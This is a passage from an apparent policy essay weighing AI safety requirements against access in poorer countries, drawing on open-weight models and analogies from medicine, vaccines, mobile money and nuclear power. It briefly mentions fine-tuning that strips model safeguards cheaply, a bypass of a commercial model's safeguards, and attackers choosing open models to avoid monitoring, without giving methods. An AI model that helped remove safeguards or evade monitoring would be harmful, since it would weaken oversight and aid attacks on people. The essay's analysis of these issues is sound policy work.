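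Other figures don't settle the question. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's models had over 3 billion downloads in six months, but that period includes months before and after the order. 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, reports that open models handled nearly a third of the AI requests on Vercel, a platform for web developers, in June, but there is no May figure for comparison. 龙 attributes the change mainly to cost and cites the bank UBS's estimate that about 60% of companies had limited their AI spending in some way.

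There is no good evidence that the 2026 restrictions moved many users to open-weight models. This isn't surprising, since the order removed a model that had been on sale for three days and left its predecessors available. A longer cut-off covering every American model would better test Gomes's argument.

### Safeguards that anyone can remove

The main argument against open release is that the developer permanently loses control of the model. Gomes himself cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a small amount of retraining can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. He replies that closed models have the same weakness, because some companies let customers retrain them. He gives the example of researchers who removed the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents.

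The reply is only partly convincing. A company that offers retraining can inspect the customer's data, test the result, close the account or withdraw the service. When Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could fix the fault for every user at once. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the faulty one can keep it. Running a model independently protects a clinic from interference by a foreign government, but it also makes it harder for the developer to stop a criminal from misusing the model.

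Criminals use open-weight models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's (2026) *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell access to models that run on a company's servers.

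This wording means that attackers have an alternative to open models. The agency doesn't say how many attacks used each, so its report can't show how far restricting open models would have reduced the total. It also found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw. But a clinic that updates its computers twice a year doesn't follow good practice, so cheap open models may harm it even if it never uses AI.

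Misuse of open models is also harder to count. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic can report only the misuse of its own products, and that the most skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid being monitored. Closed models can therefore look more dangerous in published reports simply because companies monitor their use.

Restricting the strongest closed models does little good in the long run if an open model soon catches up. The lags of two to eight months probably don't apply neatly to hacking, but if they did, attackers would have obtained something like Mythos Preview sometime between June and December 2026. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open model from January 2026, did about as well on structured cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released a month or two earlier. It was worse at finding and exploiting flaws, the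 ability that made Mythos dangerous. A restriction may therefore give defenders some extra months, and its value depends on how many defenders can install repairs in that time.

### What safety comparisons leave out

Comparisons like these mostly measure what a model can do. Poor safeguards may not make a weak model dangerous, as they would a powerful one, so open models' lag in capability has made them somewhat safer, though this protection shrinks as they improve.

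The lag has the opposite effect in medicine, where a weaker model is more dangerous for the nurse's patients. In the *HealMed* tests, open-weight models did much worse than closed ones in languages such as Swahili and Zulu. Open models can also differ a lot from one another, as the two in the safety institutes' joint test did. Openness is therefore a poor guide to whether a ministry should buy a model.

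A fair comparison would also cover the whole service. A closed product usually comes with safeguard classifiers, staff who review alerts and a way to ban abusive users, while a downloaded model has only its safety training and whatever the person running it adds. Two models that refuse the same questions in a laboratory might therefore differ greatly in safety once people use them. An open model's built-in refusals matter even less against deliberate misuse, because an attacker can remove them.

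### Who pays for the safeguards

Anyone who deploys an open model for the public has to replace the missing protections. Cliniva, an African health start-up, builds on open models and adds its own guardrails and data, according to ImpactAlpha's *From apps to infrastructure, African startups are building AI for Africa*. Its representative Yulia Sidorova says that training a local model would be very expensive, but that models without local data can become dangerous because African patients are "completely invisible" to them.

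The savings from using an open model can pay for some of this work. Suppose a ministry serves 200,000 patients who each get 5,000 tokens of answers a year. At the list prices above, those billion tokens would cost $4,400 with GLM-5.2 and $50,000 with Fable 5. The ministry could spend the $45,600 difference on an engineer and on nurses to grade answers. A programme with 20,000 patients would save only $4,560, which would pay for little of this work.

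Anthropic also offers Claude Haiku 4.5, a closed model that is older and weaker than Fable 5. It costs $5 per million tokens of output, according to 龙's article, hardly more than GLM-5.2. If Haiku is good enough for the task and the language, a small programme can get Anthropic's safeguards for almost the same price. An open model makes more sense if the programme needs to work offline, keep its data local or retrain the model in a language that closed models handle badly.

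Open weights remove one conflict between safety and access, because no company or foreign government has to approve the user. They also move much of the cost of safety from a large developer, which can spread it over millions of customers, to a ministry or start-up that can't. In Laufer and colleagues' theoretical model, a developer may also do less about safety when it expects the specialist adapting its AI to do the work.

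Poorer countries can share that cost more easily with open models than with closed ones. If one group tests a model in Hausa and fixes the problems it finds, it can publish the improved version for clinics in Nigeria, Niger and Ghana to download. The group still needs ongoing funding, because newer models will replace the one it fixed.

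## What medicines, vaccines, mobile money and nuclear power show

Poorer countries have shared safety tests for medicines since 2001, but sharing one test among many countries is still a plan for AI. Vaccines, mobile money and nuclear power also show what happened when people waited for safety and when they didn't. Each case applies to AI only to the extent that AI shares the features that led to those results.

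### One review for many buyers

In 2000, about one in a thousand people with HIV in Africa had access to treatment. The companies that held the patents charged $10,000 to $15,000 per person a year. In February 2001, Cipla, an Indian maker of generic drugs, offered a three-drug treatment for $350.

*A quiet revolution in global public health* ('t Hoen, Hogerzeil and colleagues, 2014) reports that doubts about quality remained an obstacle. Most international buyers doubted that India's regulators could vouch for the drugs, and many of the countries that needed them couldn't check for themselves. The worry was reasonable, since in an unpublished South African study of combination pills for tuberculosis, simple tests found the key ingredient, but in 6 of the 10 samples the body could not absorb it.

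The World Health Organization (WHO) responded in March 2001 with a scheme called prequalification. A manufacturer submits data on a drug's purity, how well it keeps in tropical heat, and whether the body absorbs it as well as it absorbs the original. International experts review the data and then inspect the factory. If the drug passes, UN agencies may buy it. The Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, later decided to pay only for drugs that had passed this review or a strict national one. By 2012, 6.5 million of the 8 million people on HIV treatment were taking prequalified drugs.

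The prequalification label helps buyers identify good medicines. *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines* cites a 2008 survey in which 3 of 83 prequalified medicines failed quality tests, compared with 29 of 48 others. The review may not explain the whole difference, because companies that apply are probably better to begin with, but buyers only need to know which drugs are good.

Prequalification is the best historical case for the precondition position, and it involves a requirement as well as investment. Donors hesitated to buy cheap generics until somebody checked their quality. In the model of net benefit, the check increased A, the number of users. An outside assessment published by WHO (2019) estimates that each dollar spent running prequalification helps save $30 to $40, and that the savings may give about 400 million more patients a year access to treatment, tests or vaccines.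 The patient estimate assumes donors spend all the savings on the same kinds of products. The assessors interviewed manufacturers, regulators and donors but no patients, and they acknowledge that other organisations contributed to the savings. New donor money and looser patent rules arrived at about the same time, and without them a quality label would have achieved much less.

Rivals of the generic companies also used safety as an argument against access. A trade body for large drug companies questioned whether WHO's standards were strict enough. The US government insisted on buying only branded drugs for its own AIDS programme, citing doubts about quality. Cipla's three-in-one pill cost less than $140 a year, while a similar branded treatment cost at least $562 and meant taking six pills a day, so the same money would have treated at most a quarter as many people with the branded drugs.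 Randall Tobias, who ran the American programme and had once led the drug company Eli Lilly, said "Nobody really knows" whether the generics matched the originals, although WHO had set up its review to answer that question.

Buyers of AI can't judge its quality either, and donors could likewise insist on a shared test. But an approved pill is the same in every country, while a chatbot that is safe in English may not be safe in Hausa, and its supplier can change it overnight. A prequalification scheme for AI would have to approve a specific version for a specific language and task, and repeat the test after each major update.

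It would also have to start small. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that in late 2019, after 18 years of prequalification, only about 17% of the medicines on WHO's essential list had a prequalified supplier. WHO already prequalifies some medical devices, and *Should Digital Interventions for HIV Self-Testing Be Regulated* raises the possibility of adding digital tools for HIV self-testing.

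### Years behind the first approval

Medicines also provide the best evidence that safety requirements can delay access in poorer countries. *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Ahonkhai, Martins and colleagues, 2016) studied 205 products that WHO prequalified between 2009 and 2012. It typically took 4 to 7 years from a company's first application, usually in a rich country, to approval in the last of 20 sub-Saharan countries.

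| Stage | Typical time |
|---|---|
| WHO review of a drug that a strict regulator had approved | 4 months |
| WHO review of a vaccine that a strict regulator had approved | 16 months, 9 of them waiting for the manufacturer |
| WHO review of a generic from an emerging market | 27 months, 16 of them waiting for the manufacturer |
| Approval by African regulators afterwards | 1 to 2 years |
| Gap between a company's first and last applications, new drugs | 52 months |
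| Gap between a company's first and last applications, vaccines | 78 months |

Much of this was repetition. WHO inspected vaccine factories that strict regulators had already inspected, and African regulators often repeated the work. The 12-month difference between vaccines and drugs in the first two rows is a rough measure of the time this added, although some vaccine makers also lacked data that poorer countries needed.

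The last two rows show why regulators don't deserve all the blame for the lag. Many companies applied in one African country after another over several years, because the markets were small. Regulators share some of the blame because each asked for its own paperwork, including a certificate of approval elsewhere that often arrived late, but they couldn't approve drugs that companies hadn't submitted. The HIV drug tenofovir won American approval in October 2001. By early 2006, according to *Coming together to improve access to medicines*, its maker had registered it in only five sub-Saharan countries, and it had not applied in South Africa until late 2005. *Evaluation of Drug Trials in High-, Middle-, and Low-Income Countries* cites research linking such lags both to slow or fragmented regulation and to less profitable markets.

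Regulators can approve medicines faster by relying on one another's reviews. *Availability of medical abortion medicines in eight countries* found that approval can take 90 days when they do this, compared with up to five years otherwise. A fast track doesn't prevent a backlog if the regulator has too few staff. *An analysis of the registration of essential medicines in Namibia* reports that the country's fast track took an average of 53 days in 2012, yet over 700 applications were waiting between 2011 and 2014 and the backlog kept growing.

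Lenacapavir, an injection given twice a year to prevent HIV, shows how much faster the system can now work. The United States approved it in June 2025. WHO's *First lenacapavirs prequalified* (2025) says the agency prequalified it in 36 days by relying on the European regulator's review. Experts from Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe had contributed to that review, according to AllAfrica, and South Africa approved the drug three weeks after WHO prequalified it. Fortune (2025) quotes the head of Gilead, the manufacturer, as saying it was the first new HIV medicine to reach sub-Saharan Africa in the same year as its American approval. By April 2026 nine African countries had received it, according to the Global Fund (2026).

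This did not require lowering the standard of evidence. But unlike tenofovir, lenacapavir also had donors committed to buying it and a manufacturer ready to ship it. A drug without them might be approved just as quickly and still not reach patients.

The lesson about repetition applies well to AI. English hospitals lost time approving the same chest-scan tool one by one, much as African regulators did inspecting the same factory. Relying on another country's checks is harder for AI, because so much of a chatbot's safety depends on local language and practice. Even medicines have this problem to some extent. Ahonkhai and colleagues mention a tuberculosis treatment that African clinics couldn't use because its maker had never tested it in people with HIV. Countries could sensibly accept a foreign institute's tests of whether an AI helps with weapons or hacking, and spend local money on testing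 its answers about doses and symptoms in the local language.

### A scare that spread to other vaccines

After dengue cases rose from 2012 to 2015, the Philippines began giving schoolchildren a new vaccine, Sanofi's Dengvaxia, in early 2016. In November 2017 Sanofi announced that the vaccine could make a later infection more severe in people who had not had dengue before vaccination. By the time the government suspended the programme, over 830,000 children had received at least one dose, according to *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*.

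Most of the vaccinated children were not in the group at risk. The paper cites an estimate that 80% to 85% of children that age in the targeted regions had already had dengue, which would leave roughly 125,000 to 166,000 who had not. But parents couldn't tell whether their child had had it. The public and the media widely blamed the vaccine for dengue deaths among vaccinated children, although it gives only partial protection even to children who have had dengue before.

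Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo (2018), in *Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare*, compared surveys from before and after.

| Share strongly agreeing that vaccines are | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Important | 93% | 32% |
| Safe | 82% | 21% |
| Effective | 82% | 22% |

These answers concern all vaccines, not just Dengvaxia. Some people may only have moved from agreeing strongly to agreeing mildly, but general vaccination rates also fell. *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance* says that this made it easier for measles and polio to spread. The scare was not the only cause, since coverage was already dangerously low, according to Fortune. By the end of 2019, confidence had partly recovered but not to its 2015 level, according to *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake*.

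The Dengvaxia case supports the claim that one unsafe product can reduce the use of safe ones, a part of the precondition position that has otherwise been hard to prove. It also suggests that high trust does little to prevent this. In 2015 the Philippines was among the ten countries with the most confidence in vaccines. Similarly, people in emerging economies now report more trust in AI than people in rich countries do.

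How officials respond also matters. In *Dramatic drop in public confidence after Philippines dengue vaccine controversy*, LSHTM, the London university that led the survey, blames the drop on the country's highly politicised reaction and notes that other countries responded to the same news by changing guidelines and labels. So a health ministry that adopts a chatbot needs a plan for announcing faults as well as tests for finding them.

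As with Sanofi's vaccine, AI's average benefit can hide harm to a minority. The business adviser in Kenya, for example, helped strong firms and hurt weak ones. Unlike a dose of vaccine, a chatbot can be corrected after people have started using it. But Sanofi found the problem because it kept studying the vaccine after launch. If nobody follows a chatbot's users, a similar fault could go unnoticed for much longer.

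### The vaccine that America withdrew

RotaShield was the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children. The United States licensed it in 1998, and its manufacturer, Wyeth, withdrew it a year later because it sometimes caused intussusception, a dangerous blockage of the bowel. *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* (Bhan and Green, 2011) puts the risk at about one in 10,000 vaccinated infants. VAX Report's *Vaccines enter battle against an intestinal virus* gives an American government estimate of between one in 4,500 and one in 9,500.

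Rotavirus killed 20 to 60 children a year in the United States and about 500,000 in Africa and Asia. If each region vaccinated a million infants, a risk of one in 10,000 would mean about 100 bowel blockages in each. The United States has around four million births a year, so the vaccine could prevent at most 5 to 15 deaths among those million infants. In a country where one child in 200 dies of rotavirus, a vaccine that worked only half the time would prevent 2,500 deaths. Even if every blockage there were fatal and the risk were the higher one in 4,500, the vaccine would save about eleven children for each one it killed.

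Withdrawal was therefore defensible in America but, on these numbers, a mistake for the poorest countries. The harm per user, h, was similar in both, but the value per user, v, was hundreds of times greater in the poorest countries. The bioethicist Charles Weijer called it "imperialistic" to apply the American standard in a country where so many children were dying.

American officials foresaw the consequences abroad, according to *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* (2012), which draws on meeting transcripts and interviews with former officials and advisers. The paper also concludes that concern for public confidence in American vaccination, amid several unrelated scares, significantly shaped their decision. They were trying to avoid at home the kind of collapse in confidence that the Philippines later suffered, and children elsewhere bore much of the risk.

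Bhan and Green write that the failure to test and deploy RotaShield in developing countries may have caused millions of deaths. That estimate is probably too high, because preventing that many deaths would have required poor countries to vaccinate most of their children almost at once, with a vaccine that worked nearly as well there as in rich countries. The United States licensed the next two rotavirus vaccines in 2006 and 2008, but by July 2011 no low-income country had put either into its national programme, in large part because of their price. If RotaShield had stayed on sale and spread equally slowly, it would have reached few of the poorest children before about 2003. If it had then reached 40% of them and worked half the time, it would have prevented about 100,000 deaths a year.

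The delay did lead to safer vaccines. The developers of the next two tested each in more than 60,000 infants to check for the same side effect. *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination* models their use in 135 poorer countries and estimates one extra blockage per 46,000 children, with 74,000 deaths prevented and 201 caused. *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* cites data from seven African countries that show no significant increase in risk. The safety work was worthwhile, but the trials could have gone ahead while high-risk countries used the existing vaccine.

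The June 2026 order against Fable 5 resembles the RotaShield decision, because Washington judged the danger by its own standards and people everywhere lost the product. AI differs in two ways. First, nobody has shown that a chatbot prevents deaths on anything like this scale, so the loss from withdrawing one is harder to establish. Second, RotaShield endangered only the children who received it, so their own countries could weigh the risk against the benefit. A model that helps attackers break into banks endangers people in other countries, so the country that wants it can't reasonably decide alone. The objection to exporting American standards is therefore strong for a medical chatbot but much weaker for a hacking tool.

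### M-PESA started before the rules

M-PESA, one of Wiaterek and Perlo's two examples, lets people send money by phone and withdraw it as cash from local shops. The telephone company Safaricom launched it in Kenya in March 2007, with early funding from the British government and Vodafone. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that it had lifted 194,000 households, about 2% of those in Kenya, out of poverty.

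Kenya had no law for such a service. The central bank studied the plan and sent Safaricom a letter saying it had no objection, on certain conditions. Customers' money had to sit in a trust account at a commercial bank, where Safaricom couldn't spend it. After banks complained, the government ordered a review, which let the service continue. Parliament passed a payments law in 2011, and detailed regulations followed in 2014, when most Kenyan adults were already using mobile money.

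Mobile money in Kenya is a poor example of safety rules creating a market, but it did have safety protections. The trust account protected savers from the most serious risk, and the regulator kept watching. Kenya had safety investment and a few targeted requirements from the start, and waited to set general requirements until it knew what the service looked like. This is close to the approach that follows from Koh and Sanguanmoo's theory.

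Countries that required banks to run mobile money services had less success with them. Nigeria's 2009 rules barred telephone companies from leading such services. In the World Bank's 2017 survey of financial access, 73% of adults in Kenya had a mobile money account, compared with 6% in Nigeria. The rules can't explain all of that gap. Safaricom dominated Kenya's phone market and already had shops across the country, and many Kenyans working in cities needed a cheap way to send money home.

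Strict rules did less harm in India because public investment made them cheap to comply with. India also kept payments under the control of banks, and Kenyan-style mobile money never took off there, but the state built a national identity system and a shared payments network.

A ministry could allow a medical chatbot into a few clinics on terms like M-PESA's, with a short list of conditions and a regulator who can inspect the records. The analogy is imperfect because a patient who gets the wrong advice may never find out, whereas a mobile money customer notices a missing payment at once and complains.

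### Identity checks that grow with the account

Banks have to identify their customers to prevent money laundering, but requiring a passport or a utility bill excludes people who have neither. Many regulators now scale the check to the size of the account. Someone holding a few dollars needs little or no documentation, and the requirements increase for people who move thousands. A criminal gains little from a very small account, so regulators give up little safety by making one easy to open.

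Ghana adopted three such levels in 2015. The share of adults with a mobile money account rose from 13% in 2014 to 39% in 2017, according to the World Bank's surveys. The effect of the levels is hard to isolate because the same reform let telephone companies run the services, which may have mattered more. South Africa made a narrower change in 2004, when it waived proof of address for small accounts. Banks then opened about six million basic accounts in four years, though many soon fell out of use.

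OpenAI and Anthropic follow the same logic in their levels for security work, putting the heaviest checks on the most dangerous abilities. But ten small accounts can move only ten small sums, while a single answer from a model could be enough to cause serious harm, and a company can't easily cap an answer the way a bank caps a balance. Scaled checks will therefore work best for AI where the danger comes from volume, as with spam or mass fraud, or where the company can separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones.

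### Why Bataan never ran

Wiaterek and Perlo's other example is the nuclear plant at Bataan, which the government of Ferdinand Marcos ordered from the American company Westinghouse in the 1970s. It cost over $2 billion and has never produced commercial power. Filipinos finished paying for it in 2007.

Safety was a large part of the reason. The plant stands near a dormant volcano and earthquake faults. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Marcos halted construction for an inquiry, which judged the plant unsafe as designed. The changes that followed raised the price.

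But the plant was nearly complete when a popular uprising removed Marcos in February 1986, and by then it had become a symbol of his government's corruption. Westinghouse had paid large commissions to one of Marcos's associates, although an American jury later cleared the company of bribery. The Chernobyl disaster came two months after the uprising, and the new president, Corazon Aquino, decided not to run the plant. Plants of a similar Westinghouse design in Slovenia and South Korea started up in the early 1980s and ran for decades, so the basic design doesn't explain the outcome. The site, the corruption, the change of government and Chernobyl all contributed, and nobody can say whether the plant would have opened without one of them.

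The Bataan case does support checking a project before the money is spent. An independent study of the site and the contract would have cost a tiny fraction of $2 billion. Amsterdam lost far less on Smart Check because the city stopped before relying on it. A national data centre, or a welfare system built around one supplier, could become a costly failure like Bataan. A chatbot trial in ten clinics doesn't carry that risk, because the ministry can end it next month.

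### Safety commitments in return for access

Nuclear power is also the model for the most ambitious proposal to combine safety and access. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology through Atoms for Peace, a programme that led to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons and let the agency's inspectors account for their nuclear material. In return they can get help with reactors and with using nuclear technology in medicine and farming.

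*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), published by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), considers a similar bargain for AI. It starts from a collective action problem. All countries may gain if everyone follows common safety standards, but each may do better by ignoring them to help its own industry. Suppose a country expects to gain 3 from going its own way and 2 from joining an agreement. If the leading AI countries offer members benefits worth another 2, joining brings a gain of 4 and becomes the better choice.

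Those benefits could be resources for building AI (such as computing power and training), access to finished systems, or a share of the profits. Members would commit to developing AI safely and keeping high-risk models away from non-members. Leading countries might gain too, because a country that expects a share of the benefits has less reason to take risks in a race it will probably lose.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) takes a different lesson from medicine. It suggests combining patent pools, in which owners license their inventions together on easier terms, with safeguards against misuse. It also suggests that poorer countries lead a review of AI's benefits and harms after release.

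The nuclear bargain is a poor fit for much of what poorer countries need. Its inspectors look for material that could go into a bomb, while the country that owns a reactor is mainly responsible for running it safely. An AI version would similarly address dangerous models more than AI that recommends wrong doses. It would also be harder to verify, because inspectors can weigh uranium, but anyone who has a model's parameters can copy them. Promises failed even with nuclear material when India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

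Dennis and colleagues raise several objections themselves. Sharing may spread dangerous abilities, and sharing technology may bring a lagging country close enough to the leaders that it races harder. Sharing money is safer in that respect. Sharing may also be redundant, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were already available in most countries by January 2025. The growth of open-weight models has strengthened that objection. A government won't promise much in return for something its citizens can download, so the leading countries would have to offer things that are still scarce, such as computing power, money or the restricted models.

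Coercion is the objection that should worry poorer countries most. A powerful state could threaten to withdraw benefits to extract concessions unrelated to safety, or could break its promises altogether. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that had planned around the promised benefits might then be worse off than if it had never had them. When the June order cut off foreign users of Fable 5 within days of its launch, there was no treaty they could appeal to.

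A supplier can switch off online access immediately, which makes it useful for enforcing the agreement but dangerous to depend on. Nobody can take back a trained engineer or a power line, so those benefits are safer for the recipient but give the leading countries little leverage over a member that cheats. Both sides might accept a mixture, such as permanent help with skills and infrastructure and revocable access to the most dangerous models.

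Under the nuclear treaty, countries gave up weapons that some of them could have built. Most poorer countries can't build a frontier model, so they also have little to bargain with. If their governments refused to sign, the rural nurse's patients would go without. Dennis and colleagues avoid part of this problem by recommending that willing donors pay for basic digital infrastructure and development projects immediately, since these carry little risk, while countries negotiate over the rest.
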